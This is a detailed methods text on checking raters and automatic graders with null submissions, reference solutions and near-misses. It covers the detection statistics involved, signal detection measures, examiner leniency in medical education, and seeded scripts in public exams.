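A later calculation can also give a blank response a score above zero. To compare models on different categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a second score, which sets the lowest possible total to 0% and the highest to 100%. With criteria worth +5, +3 and −2, the possible totals run from −2 to 8, so a blank's total of 0 becomes 20% again. If every criterion in a category is a penalty, a blank gets 100%. An advantage of the second score is that it stays the same when a fault is reworded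 as the absence of a fault, but researchers who use it need to calculate the score a blank should get.

The coding in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) has a similar effect because a response gets a 1 for each pitfall it avoids. But a blank response would not avoid them all, because the judge also counts some omissions as pitfalls.

Researchers can also make the two points conditional on an attempt, for example by awarding them only if the response recommends some treatment. A blank then gets zero, and so does boilerplate that names no treatment. The condition must refer to content, because boilerplate would satisfy a rule that only required some text. But a one-word answer naming the wrong drug still gets 20%, as long as the drug is not an antibiotic. Rescaling would give that answer zero, which seems fairer.

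### Tasks where doing nothing is correct

If a passenger asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, the agent should leave the booking unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so a do-nothing run cannot serve as a null for this task.

*Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic graders for agent tasks, found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. A no-op run, in which the agent does nothing, passes the database comparison on all of them. On 23 of the tasks, the grader checks nothing else, so the no-op run gets full marks. The grader has followed its rule correctly, but it cannot distinguish a correct decision to change nothing from inaction.

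Researchers can find tasks where doing nothing is correct by comparing the final state after the null with the final state after the reference solution. If the states match, researchers can drop the task from the floor check or replace the null with a wrong action, such as granting the forbidden refund. They can also require the agent to explain its refusal, so that an empty response fails. Running a no-op on every task also reveals tasks that start out already solved. *Anchor* did this for all 300 of its tasks, and each run scored zero.

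### Getting the null past filters and suspicion

The tutoring system *ITAS* filters out empty submissions, so blanks cannot test its grader. They are still useful for testing whether the system as a whole lets students pass without writing anything.

Researchers could test the grader by submitting a comment or a few lines of irrelevant code. A harder test would be a program that only prints the expected output. The *ITAS* grader is meant to reject correct output if the student has bypassed the underlying concept, so it should fail that program.

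An instruction in the prompt can similarly make a null easier to reject. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, includes a rule for problematic answers in its German prompt. The rule lists empty answers, placeholders, gibberish and off-topic text, and refers to a separate screening criterion for rubrics that have one. This is good practice for grading, but a model that rejects a blank under this prompt may just be following the rule, so researchers should also try a null that the prompt does not mention.

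Human raters must not recognise the null as a test. If they do, they may take more care over it than over the real responses, and the check will make them look better than they are. The null should therefore have the same format as the real responses and appear at an unpredictable point in the batch. Human raters will also notice repeated boilerplate, so they need several versions of the null. One version is enough for a model judge that sees each response separately. Using the same text for every question also helps identify loose criteria, because a question on which the null scores well probably has one.

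Disguising a null item makes its correct score less certain. A blank clearly deserves to fail, but a rater may guess that it is a test. A more believable null contains more material, some of which may deserve credit. For example, a rater who passes an off-topic essay may have found a relevant paragraph in it. One precaution is to have a subject expert who is not one of the raters look for anything the rubric would reward, and to rewrite the null until the expert finds nothing. Disguise is unnecessary if real blanks are common, as they are in *ITAS*, because a human marker who often sees them has no reason to be suspicious of another one.

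### Pairing nulls with reference solutions

Researchers should pair nulls with reference solutions to catch raters who fail everything. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair failing computer systems, calls this a both-ways check. For each task, a scripted repair scored 1.0 and an agent that did nothing scored 0.0. The researchers repeat both runs in every experiment, so they would notice if a task's checks had changed. All 300 of *Anchor*'s reference solutions also got full marks.

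Reference solutions can reveal grader faults that nulls would miss, because a grader that can't run its tests still fails nulls, as it should. Before its main experiment, *AfterVibe* ran two graders on the code that developers had adopted for 81 tasks. At least one grader failed the code on nine of the tasks, but the code was not at fault in any of the nine. In four cases, the tests needed software that the grading environment lacked. In three, the system had extracted no tests or had named one that did not exist. In the other two, the correct change deleted the only test file, and the grader counted the empty result as a failure.

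A single reference solution may not be enough, because a grader that only compares responses with the answer key would pass that solution. Researchers can add a second correct answer that looks different. One of Chen's checks requires a grader to accept an alternative spelling of a required output. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) requires its graders of video-game code to pass two different programs that behave the same way.

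Chen also tested the checks by planting seven kinds of fault in graders, including one that made a grader pass everything. The full set of eight checks detected all seven.

### A ladder from null to reference

Nulls and reference solutions test a rater only at the two extremes of quality. To see what the rater does in between, researchers can add partial work and near-misses, and fix the correct score for each.

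Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, give a rule for this. They generate computer tasks for training agents, and each task has a grader *e* that scores the final state of the computer from 0 to 1. They accept a task only if:

- *e*(start state) = 0
- *e*(success state) = 1
- *e*(wrong state) < 1, for every wrong state they try

A language model creates the wrong states by imitating realistic mistakes. It changes a detail, skips a step, or completes one only partly. If the grader breaks the rule, another model rewrites the grader, and the tests run again until the grader passes or reaches the repair limit.

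The third condition is weak because a wrong state that scores 0.95 would satisfy it. That is acceptable if only a perfect score counts as success, but in a study with a pass mark of 0.8, wrong states should have to score below 0.8.

*AfterVibe* uses two graders, and its pass rates given earlier came from the one that checks verification conditions (specific questions about what the code should do). The other grader runs tests based on commands the developer used while writing the code. To make the partial code, a language model removed about half of the blocks in each change.

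| Code submitted | Passed verification conditions | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 100% | 100% |
| Partial code | 47.0% | 42.4% |
| Unchanged code | 0% | 58.0% |
| Code from another task | 1.4% | 51.4% |

The 100% figures are true by construction. On the two nulls, the tests did far worse than the verification conditions. Many of the test commands existed before the change, and some only check that the code builds, so they can pass without the requested work. On partial code, the two graders were about equally lenient. The tests passed unchanged code more often than partial code, perhaps because removing half of a change can break a program that worked before.

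Some of the passes for partial code may be deserved, because removing part of a solution doesn't always make it wrong. *Veritas* cut lines from correct scripts to create faulty solutions. Of the cut scripts that the graders accepted, 33 had exactly the same effect as the original, because the cut had removed only printed output, a check or another line that made no difference. Researchers should therefore run each partial solution and confirm that its result is wrong before they blame a rater for passing it.

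Che and colleagues control their near-misses more tightly. Each one lacks exactly one required capability, and at least one test scenario must expose that gap. The grader must also fail a naive solution with common errors. When they built graders without the near-misses, some incorrect programs written by AI agents passed.

A near-miss can also expose a bad rubric. Under the medical rubric above, a response with the correct diagnosis, no antibiotics and ten times the correct dose gets 7 points out of 10. If the pass mark is 60%, even a careful rater must pass it. The response still passes after rescaling, with 62.5% against a pass mark of 50%. To fail this response, the researchers would have to make a safe dose a condition of passing.

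## How many null items to use and when to call a rater failed

One null submission is enough to catch a rater who passes everything. Most poor raters are less consistent, so researchers need to decide how many nulls to give each rater and how many passes to tolerate.

### What a given number of nulls can detect

Let *f* be the share of nulls that a rater would pass in the long run. If the verdicts are independent, the rater passes all *k* nulls with probability *f*^*k* and rejects all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*.

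An always-pass rater has an *f* of 1 and therefore passes the first null. A rater who reads only half of the responses and passes the rest has an *f* of 0.5. One null misses this rater half the time, but with five nulls the rater has only a 3% chance (0.5^5) of passing them all. A rater who does pass all five therefore probably rejects very little.

A rater who rejects every null may still have an *f* above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the largest rate that is still plausible when a small drug trial finds no side effects. For raters, it is the value of *f* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *f*)^*k* equal to 0.05 gives:

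upper bound on *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Nulls (*k*) | Chance of catching a rater who passes 50% of nulls | Chance of catching a rater who passes 10% | 95% upper bound on *f* if the rater passes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 26% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 96% | 10% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 5% |

"Catching" a rater here means the rater passes at least one null. For more than 30 trials, 3/*k* approximates the upper bound well. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

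Carter and Woolson also use the formula to choose a sample size. Up to 31% of patients on one dose of the cancer drug cisplatin can lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. By the same reasoning, if a rater passes none of 59 nulls, we can be 95% confident that the rater's pass rate on nulls is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 nulls with no passes.

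Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and shows that a clean result is stronger evidence when the two possibilities being compared are further apart. Suppose a careful rater passes 2% of nulls by mistake. This rater is about 840 times as likely to reject ten nulls out of ten as one who passes half of all nulls, but only 1.4 times as likely as one who passes 5%. Ten nulls can therefore rule out gross inattention but not mild carelessness. Kaur also points out that a test provides no evidence if safe and unsafe models fail it equally often. Likewise, a null is useless if it is disguised so well that careful raters pass it as often as careless ones.

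Each null also takes time that the rater could have spent on real work. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, for workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Control items with known answers show how far each worker tends to guess too high or too low, so researchers can subtract that bias. In the simplest case, the best number of control items is roughly the square root of the number of items each worker answers. For 100 items, the exact formula gives nine. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, it gives 15. A floor check has a different purpose, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that ten nulls in 100 responses is not excessive.

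Liu and colleagues found that researchers can use even fewer control items if they also score each worker by agreement with the others. That would be risky here because the method relies on most workers being roughly right, and a panel of raters who pass everything would agree with each other perfectly.

The difficulty of the control items matters as well as their number. In *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys*, Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues (2019) gave 2,526 Americans eight attention checks: four hard ones, which 25–58% of people passed, and four easy ones, which 61–90% passed. With only the hard checks or only the easy ones, cleanly separating inattentive people from the rest required dropping at least 40% of the sample. With all eight, it required dropping 20%, and two hard checks with two easy ones did nearly as well. A floor check could similarly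 combine blanks with off-topic answers or false claims of completion.

### The two-of-ten rule

If each rater gets ten nulls, the strictest rule would fail anyone who passes even one, but a careful rater may occasionally click the wrong button. If that happens on 2% of nulls, the chance of passing at least one in ten is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. The chance of passing exactly one is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98^9, or 16.7%, which leaves a 1.6% chance of passing two or more. Failing only raters who pass two or more therefore spares nearly all careful raters and still catches 98.9% of those who pass half of all nulls on average.

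| Share of nulls the rater passes in the long run | Fails a one-pass rule | Fails a two-pass rule | Fails a three-pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 26.4% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 94.5% |

Factories have long used rules like this. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page from the US standards agency's handbook, describes plans in which an inspector counts the defects in a sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, defines the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting a batch whose defect rate is at the agreed limit. If the limit for raters is 2%, the two-of-ten rule has a producer's risk of 1.6%.

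The rule misses most raters who pass 10% of nulls, so a rater it doesn't fail may still be careless. If a rater passes one of ten nulls, the 95% upper bound on *f* is 39%, compared with 26% if the rater passes none.

The threshold should depend on how hard the nulls are. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of automatic image captions, used a crowdsourcing platform that required workers to answer at least 70% of its hidden control questions correctly. That may be reasonable for questions that need some judgement. With ten blank submissions, however, a rater could pass three and still meet the threshold, as would 17% of raters who pass nulls half the time.

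Harder nulls can also make the two-of-ten rule too strict. Suppose a careful rater wrongly passes 0.5% of blanks and 10% of off-topic essays. With five of each, this rater would fail 9% of the time instead of 1.6%. Researchers can estimate these rates by first trying the nulls on raters they trust.

### Screening many raters

A rule's error rate matters more when the rule applies to many raters. If 200 raters are all careful, the one-pass rule fails about 37 of them, the two-pass rule about three, and the three-pass rule probably none. The two-pass rule has a 96% chance of failing at least one of them.

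Now suppose ten of the 200 raters pass half of all nulls and the other 190 are careful. The two-pass rule fails nearly all of the ten, but it also fails about three careful raters, so almost a quarter of those who fail are careful. If only one of the 200 were a poor rater, most of those who failed would be careful.

A three-pass rule would avoid most of these mistakes, but it would catch only 32% of raters who pass a fifth of all nulls, compared with 62% for the two-pass rule. A retest may be better. NIST mentions plans in which the inspector takes another sample before a final decision. The researchers could give ten new nulls to the 13 or so raters who failed, without explaining the extra work, and apply the two-pass rule again. On average, 9.8 of the ten poor raters and 0.05 of the 190 careful ones would fail both times.

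These calculations assume that one slip does not make another more likely, but a tired rater might make several in a row. If the correlation between any two of a careful rater's verdicts on nulls were 0.1, their chance of failing the two-pass rule would rise from 1.6% to about 4.4%, and the rule would fail about nine careful raters out of 200. The retest would also clear fewer of them if they were still tired, so it should take place on another day.

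### Lenient raters and raters who cannot discriminate

Two raters can pass the same share of nulls for different reasons. Signal detection theory has separate measures for a rater's ability to tell good work from bad (*d′*, or d-prime) and readiness to pass work (*c*, the criterion).

The theory assumes that a rater forms an impression of each response and passes it if the impression exceeds a cut-off. Impressions vary, so valid work produces one bell curve of impressions and invalid work another, usually lower. *d′* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. *c* is the distance of the cut-off from the point where the curves cross. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which in the terms used for raters are:

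*d′* = z(true positive rate) − z(false-pass rate)

*c* = −[z(true positive rate) + z(false-pass rate)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the rater cannot tell valid work from invalid work, and a negative *c* means the rater leans toward passing.

Suppose Raters A and B each mark 100 valid and 100 invalid responses. Both pass 50 of the invalid ones, but A passes 99 of the valid ones and B passes 50.

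| Rater | True positive rate | False-pass rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 99% | 50% | 2.33 | −1.16 |
| Rater A with a stricter cut-off | 87.8% | 12.2% | 2.33 | 0 |
| Rater B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Both raters would almost certainly fail the two-of-ten rule if they treated nulls the same way. But Rater A is lenient and can still tell good work from bad. Moving the cut-off to the neutral point would reduce Rater A's false-pass rate to 12.2%, though it would also fail more valid work. Rater B's two rates would stay equal at any cut-off, so moving it would not help. Balanced accuracy separates ability from leniency less well. Rater A's rises from 74.5% to 87.8% with the stricter cut-off, although the rater's ability has not changed.

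Calculating *d′* requires reference solutions as well as nulls, because nulls give only the false-pass rate. A *d′* from blanks and perfect answers will be higher than one from ordinary good and bad work, and *c* may not carry over to other material either. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* calculated both measures for each examiner of a set of scans, and it treats *c* as a description of how the examiner judged those cases, not as a stable trait.

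The formula for *d′* also assumes that the two curves are normal and equally wide, which researchers cannot confirm from pass-or-fail verdicts. If the raters gave scores, researchers can instead calculate how often a valid response outscores an invalid one, counting ties as half. This share is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and it does not depend on the pass mark. The lenient rater described earlier, who ranked the blank last but still passed it, gets 100% on this measure.

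In a small floor check, a good rater will often pass every reference solution and reject every null. The rates are then 1 and 0, for which z is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe two usual corrections:

- **Loglinear correction:** add 0.5 to the number of passes in each group and 1 to the number of responses in each group, whether or not the rates are extreme.
- **Replacement:** change a rate of 0 to 0.5/*n* and a rate of 1 to (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of responses in the group.

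They note that replacement is more common but may be less satisfactory. With ten reference solutions and ten nulls, the loglinear correction gives a rater with a perfect record pass rates of 10.5/11 for the solutions and 0.5/11 for the nulls, for a *d′* of 3.38. With 60 of each, a perfect record gives 4.80. Only the number of items differs, so researchers should compare *d′* only between raters who received the same number. For a rater who passes everything, with ten of each, the correction gives a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −1.69.

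### Where to put the nulls

Placing nulls at random, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes for control questions, keeps them unpredictable but can leave part of a session unchecked. If researchers scatter ten nulls among 100 positions, there is a 5% chance that the last 25 positions contain none, so this would happen to about ten of 200 raters. Researchers can prevent this by putting two nulls at random positions in each quarter of the session and the remaining two anywhere.

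Researchers need to check raters at the end of a session because raters may change as they tire. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items late in a shift, usually because their criterion has shifted and not because they have become less able to see faults. Researchers also need reference solutions throughout the session to tell these two causes apart. Raters who begin to pass more of everything have shifted their criterion, while those who pass more nulls but fewer reference solutions are probably losing the ability to discriminate.

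Five early nulls and five late ones are too few to show such a change in one rater, but researchers can pool the results across raters. They should then account for the tendency of one rater's verdicts to be alike. Suppose 200 raters see ten nulls each and pass 100 of the 2,000. Every rater might pass about 5%, or ten raters might pass everything and the rest nothing. Treating all 2,000 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If ten raters account for all the passes, the correct figure is about 1.5 points, because each rater provides only one independent observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors that covers both cases and those in between.

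Nulls also need to vary for human raters. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), workers may flag repeated control questions, and *SemStyle*'s platform never showed a worker the same question twice.

### Repeated calls to a model judge

A model judge can mark the same blank 60 times in a few minutes, but the 60 verdicts are worth far less than 60 separate nulls. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this with seven language models that judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three prompts, with some randomness in its output. If *ρ* is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, the effective number of independent verdicts is:

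effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

On the benchmark's easier questions, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Repeating the call cannot raise the effective number above 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.8, 60 calls are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The upper bound on *f* is then close to the 95% for a single null, whereas 60 independent nulls would give 5%.

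Using several models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise concludes that majority voting does not reliably improve model judges, because their votes are not independent. Researchers therefore learn much less when nine models reject a blank than when nine independent raters do.

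Nulls are better spread over many tasks. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examined a judge that checked answers against lists of required elements. The judge credited 10.4% of the absent elements and wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those present. But 25 of its 85 errors came from five of the 130 checklist lines written for particular questions, so nulls on a handful of tasks could easily have missed the worst lines. According to the paper, agreement between repeated calls with one prompt measures only the randomness in the model's output, so researchers have to vary the wording of the instructions to find out whether it affects the verdicts.

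### What to decide before seeing the data

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the verdicts can choose one that keeps the raters they like. They should therefore write down the threshold and its consequences beforehand. For a study with 20 raters, the plan might be:

1. Each rater receives ten nulls and ten reference solutions.
2. A rater who passes two or more nulls, or fails two or more reference solutions, takes a second test with new items.
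3. A rater who fails again leaves the study, and someone else re-rates that rater's work.
4. If more than four raters leave, the run is void.

The limit of four is a matter of judgement. Careful raters would almost never reach it by chance, so if five leave, the problem is probably in the instructions, the scoring rule or the nulls.

How to respond to a failure depends on why the rater failed. Retraining suits a rater like A, who can tell good work from bad but sets the standard too low. *VQA Therapy* (2023) shows how retraining can work. The researchers paid 20 crowdworkers to label images, inspected ten random tasks from each worker and gave feedback where necessary. Twelve workers had no problems at the first inspection, 18 at the second and all 20 at the third. The researchers kept monitoring the eight who had needed help, which was sensible because a worker can get ten tasks right and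 still have a fairly high error rate. Retraining does not correct the rater's earlier verdicts, so someone needs to re-rate that work.

Exclusion suits a rater like B, whose verdicts contain no information about quality. If the scoring rule is at fault, the researchers should fix it and rescore everything. If the raters are paid, the researchers can also adjust their pay. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* describes schemes that base a worker's pay on accuracy on the control questions.

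The plan should also state when researchers may discard a null. *SemStyle* revised or removed control questions that workers consistently got wrong. This is reasonable if the answer key was mistaken, but a null that nearly everyone passes may also be the best evidence of a serious problem. An expert who has not seen the verdicts should decide whether the null contains anything that deserves credit. *SemStyle* also added control questions by choosing items on which all three annotators agreed. In a floor check, three raters who pass everything would agree that a blank deserves to pass, so researchers need to rely on how they made a null, not on agreement between raters, to know that it is empty.

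Researchers should report the headline result both with and without the raters who failed. Suppose 20 raters mark equal shares of the work, 16 each pass 70% of their share, and the four who failed the check pass all of theirs. The pass rate is 76% with everyone included and 70% without the four. In a survey study, Li et al. (2022) found that ignoring inattention gave a biased picture of political attitudes. Excluding people can also distort results, so neither figure is automatically right. If the two figures lead to different conclusions, readers need to know that the result depends on which raters are included.

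The primary endpoint excludes the nulls. If raters pass 70 of 100 real responses and reject ten nulls, the pass rate is 70% (70/100), not 64% (70/110). The null results are reported alongside the pass rate, with the number and kind of nulls, how many each rater passed, and the upper bound on *f* for raters who passed none.

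## Examiners and essay scorers given work that should fail

Since at least the 1980s, medical educators have tested their own examiners by filming someone making scripted errors and counting how many examiners pass the performance. Film ensures that every examiner judges the same performance. The person on film also does some things properly, so these films are closer to near-misses than to null submissions.

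### Clinical teachers watching scripted mistakes

In *How Accurate Are Faculty Evaluations of Clinical Competence?* (Herbers, Noel and colleagues, 1989), 32 internists at an American military hospital watched an hour-long film of a resident (a doctor in specialist training) examining a man with heart failure. A qualified internist played the resident and made scripted errors. He was shown in close-up feeling for the thyroid gland several inches too high, and he never asked whether the patient was taking his medicines as prescribed.

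The internists first wrote comments on the standard open-ended form. They then answered 45 specific questions about what they had seen, and finally rated how important each part of the examination was for this patient. The three questionnaires helped to show whether an examiner who left out a criticism hadn't noticed the error, hadn't bothered to write it down, or didn't think it mattered.

| Weakness | Criticised it on the open-ended form | Rated it poor when asked directly |
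|---|---|---|
| Questions about mood and personal life | 30 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Questions about taking medicines | 5 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Heart examination | 17 of 32 | 18 of 32 |
| Thyroid examination | 4 of 32 | 10 of 32 |

Most of the internists had noticed the missing questions about medicines but had not written it down. For the heart examination, asking them directly made almost no difference. Fourteen of the 32 accepted an examination that was inadequate for finding a particular heart-valve problem, probably because they had not seen what was wrong with it. Low standards do not explain this, since all 32 said it was very important to listen for that problem in this patient.

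Of the 31 internists who gave an overall grade on the first form, eight rated the resident satisfactory, 18 marginal and five unsatisfactory. After the 45 questions, eight still rated him satisfactory. The 26% who rated him satisfactory is not a false-pass rate, because the researchers had not set a correct overall grade and, apart from the scripted errors, had designed the performance to be typical of a resident finishing training.

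Noel, Herbers and colleagues (1992), in *How well do internal medicine faculty members evaluate the clinical skills of residents?*, ran a larger trial with 203 internists from 12 hospitals, who each watched one of two filmed residents. Internists with an open-ended form recorded 30% of the resident's strengths and weaknesses, while those with a form that prompted them for details recorded 60% or more. A training film about good evaluation did not improve accuracy further. The structured form helped internists notice more, but they still disagreed about the result. Sixty-nine percent of the internists who watched one resident rated him satisfactory or better, compared with 52% for the other.

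To measure how often examiners pass bad work, researchers need performances with a known correct verdict. In *Evaluation of a novel assessment form for observing medical residents* (2008), Donato, Pangaro and colleagues had two groups of teaching doctors judge six scripted films of satisfactory and unsatisfactory performances. Both groups had an hour of training, then one used the standard form and the other used a new form with prompts, descriptions of typical behaviour and fewer scoring levels.

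| Form | Satisfactory performances passed | Unsatisfactory performances failed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | 95% | 52% | 1.70 | −0.80 |
| New form | 73% | 96% | 2.36 | 0.57 |

The values in the last two columns are approximate because they come from applying the signal detection formulas to pooled percentages. The new form seems to have improved the doctors' ability to tell good performances from bad, but it also made them much stricter. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 85%, but this gain depends on how common bad performances are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 performances are unsatisfactory. At these rates, doctors using the standard form would wrongly pass 24 of them and wrongly fail about 48 good ones. With the new form, they would wrongly pass only two but wrongly fail about 257. A study that tested the new form only with failing performances would have missed this increase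 in good performances wrongly failed.

The evidence for training examiners is weaker than the popularity of such training suggests. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent results. Some reported modest improvements in accuracy or consistency, while others found little change or only stricter marking. In one study, untrained assessors gave higher marks than trained ones. That difference alone does not show that training helped, because it would also appear if trained assessors simply marked everyone lower. Where training did help, the benefit seemed greatest for borderline performances, so blank submissions would be a poor way to measure it.

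### Why examiners pass work they know is poor

*Investigating faculty assessment of anesthesia trainees and the failing-to-fail phenomenon* (Friedman, Bould and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest test with a failing performance. The researchers asked 158 anaesthetists to pass or fail an actor who made several critical mistakes in a simulated case. They had scripted the performance to be a clear fail, but 28 of the anaesthetists (17.7%) did not fail the actor. Each anaesthetist judged only one performance, so the result does not show whether those 28 would pass everything or had made a single mistake.

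Friedman and colleagues told some participants that the grade would affect the resident's progress and others that it would not. Their abstract reports the group sizes inconsistently, so it is unclear which group was more lenient. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.14).

Researchers use the phrase "failure to fail" for supervisors who pass trainees despite judging their work unsatisfactory. For *Failure to Fail*, Dudek, Marks and Regehr interviewed 21 clinical supervisors in Ottawa about what stopped them from reporting poor performance. *The failure to fail underperforming trainees in health professions education* (Yepes-Rios, Dudek and colleagues, 2016) is a later review of 28 publications from medicine, nursing and dentistry. The barriers it identifies include assessors' professional and personal concerns, poor assessment tools, institutional culture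 and the lack of help available for trainees who fail. Assessors found it easier to fail someone when colleagues and the institution backed the decision, and when they thought about their duty to patients.

Failing a trainee often creates work. Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, describe assessors who are unsure what to document, expect to have to write a remediation plan, or fear that the trainee will challenge the result. In their survey of Australian dermatologists who supervise trainees, six of the 48 who answered the question admitted that they had failed to fail someone in the past year. These six reported more discomfort with giving bad news, averaging 3.38 on a five-point scale compared with 2.35 for the others. The group is very small, and the survey could count only supervisors who knew they had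 failed to fail someone and were willing to admit it.

Assessors may also be more lenient when they think a trainee has time to improve. *Assessors' Perspectives on the Failure to Fail Underperforming Nursing Students* (Taylor and Hambridge, 2026) cites an Australian survey in which 12% of assessors passed underperforming first-year nursing students, compared with 4.7% for second-year students and 1.3% for final-year students. If every assessor reasons this way, a weak student can reach the final year without anyone recording a problem. In *Faculty perspectives on factors influencing the passing of underperforming health profession students*, 84.8% of 33 teachers in Pakistan said that poor performers still managed to pass. The reasons the teachers gave included pity and social pressure.

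*Seeing But Not Believing* (2020), based on interviews with 22 physicians, found that some supervisors had trouble believing a trainee was performing poorly, and that this disbelief came before any reluctance to document the problem. This makes it hard to tell whether an examiner missed a fault or saw it and explained it away.

A typical floor check would miss much of this reluctance because a blank page has no author who might be upset or appeal. The anaesthetists did not know the trainee in the film or have to deliver the result in person, so the rate could well be higher among supervisors judging their own trainees. Researchers who want to measure raters' willingness to fail work, as well as their ability to see faults, should attach the usual consequences to the null. For example, if examiners must write half a page of justification to fail a real script, they should have to do the same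 to fail the null.

### Seeded scripts in public examinations

Exam boards check markers during live marking by giving them scripts, called seeds, whose marks the boards have already agreed. In England, examiners on about 73,000 contracts marked more than 17 million scripts in a year for GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams at 16 and 18, according to the exams regulator, Ofqual (2025).

Before marking starts, senior examiners choose real student responses to use as "seeds" and agree on a "definitive" mark and a tolerance for each, according to *Marking and moderation*, a government guide. The marking software then mixes the seeds at random among the other responses, and *How GCSE and A Level marking works* confirms that examiners do not know which responses are seeds. Some systems also require examiners to mark seeds correctly each time they log on, before they start marking. The number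 of seeds varies between boards. WJEC, a Welsh exam board, gives examiners eight for each question, according to its *Marking of examination scripts*. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) reports that some boards seed whole scripts and others seed single answers or groups of answers.

According to Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018), when an examiner's mark falls outside the tolerance, the system temporarily stops them from marking that question, but not others, and a team leader reviews their marking and gives feedback. Stopping only that question makes sense because the examiner may have misunderstood only one part of the mark scheme. The board can also remove an examiner permanently, and can re-mark or adjust the work already done. Adjustment helps only if the examiner is consistently too generous or too harsh.

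This procedure doesn't require any seed to be blank or worthless. Senior examiners choose seeds from real responses, so they could include an answer that deserves zero, but they could also choose only middling answers. Suppose a question is worth 10 marks, the tolerance is one mark either way, and the seeds have definitive marks of 5, 6, 6 and 7. An examiner who gives every answer 6 without reading it would be within tolerance on all four. The Indian school principals alleged that examiners marked this way when they received blurred scans. A seed worth zero would catch such an examiner immediately, but so would a seed worth 2 or 9.

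A blank has two further advantages. According to the 2018 update of *Marking consistency metrics*, some responses may have more than one legitimate mark, which the seeding system does not capture. An examiner whose mark for an essay differs from the definitive one may therefore have a defensible mark, but nobody could reasonably give marks to a blank answer unless the mark scheme did. The correct mark for a blank also does not depend on the senior examiners' standards. If they are all too generous, the definitive marks for essays will be too high, and an examiner who applied the proper standard could be stopped from marking.

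For most purposes, ordinary seeds are more useful than blanks because they test examiners on the kind of work they mark and also catch those who are too harsh. A board that already uses eight seeds per question could easily add a worthless response as another.

### Estimating severity from ordinary scripts

Researchers can also compare examiners without any control items, provided that the examiners mark some of the same scripts. The usual method is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It treats each mark as the result of several separate influences, or facets:

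ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *B* − *D* − *C* − *F*ₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that an examiner awards mark *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the mark just below it. *B* is the quality of the script, *D* is the difficulty of the question, *C* is the severity of the examiner, and *F*ₖ is how hard it is to get from mark *k* − 1 to mark *k*. The last four are measured in logits, which are natural logarithms of odds.

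When examiners can only pass or fail a script, there is a single step, so *F* can be left out. Suppose a script has a quality of 1 and the question has a difficulty of 0. An examiner with a severity of 0 has log-odds of 1 for passing the script, a probability of 73%. An examiner with a severity of 1 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 50%.

The difference in severity between two examiners can be estimated from just the scripts on which they disagree, without anyone deciding which scripts deserved to pass. Suppose Examiners A and B mark the same 1,000 scripts. A passes 60 that B fails, and B passes 20 that A fails. Under the model, the ratio of these two numbers depends only on the examiners' severities, because the quality of each script and the difficulty of the question cancel out. B is therefore more severe than A by ln(60/20), or about 1.1 logits.

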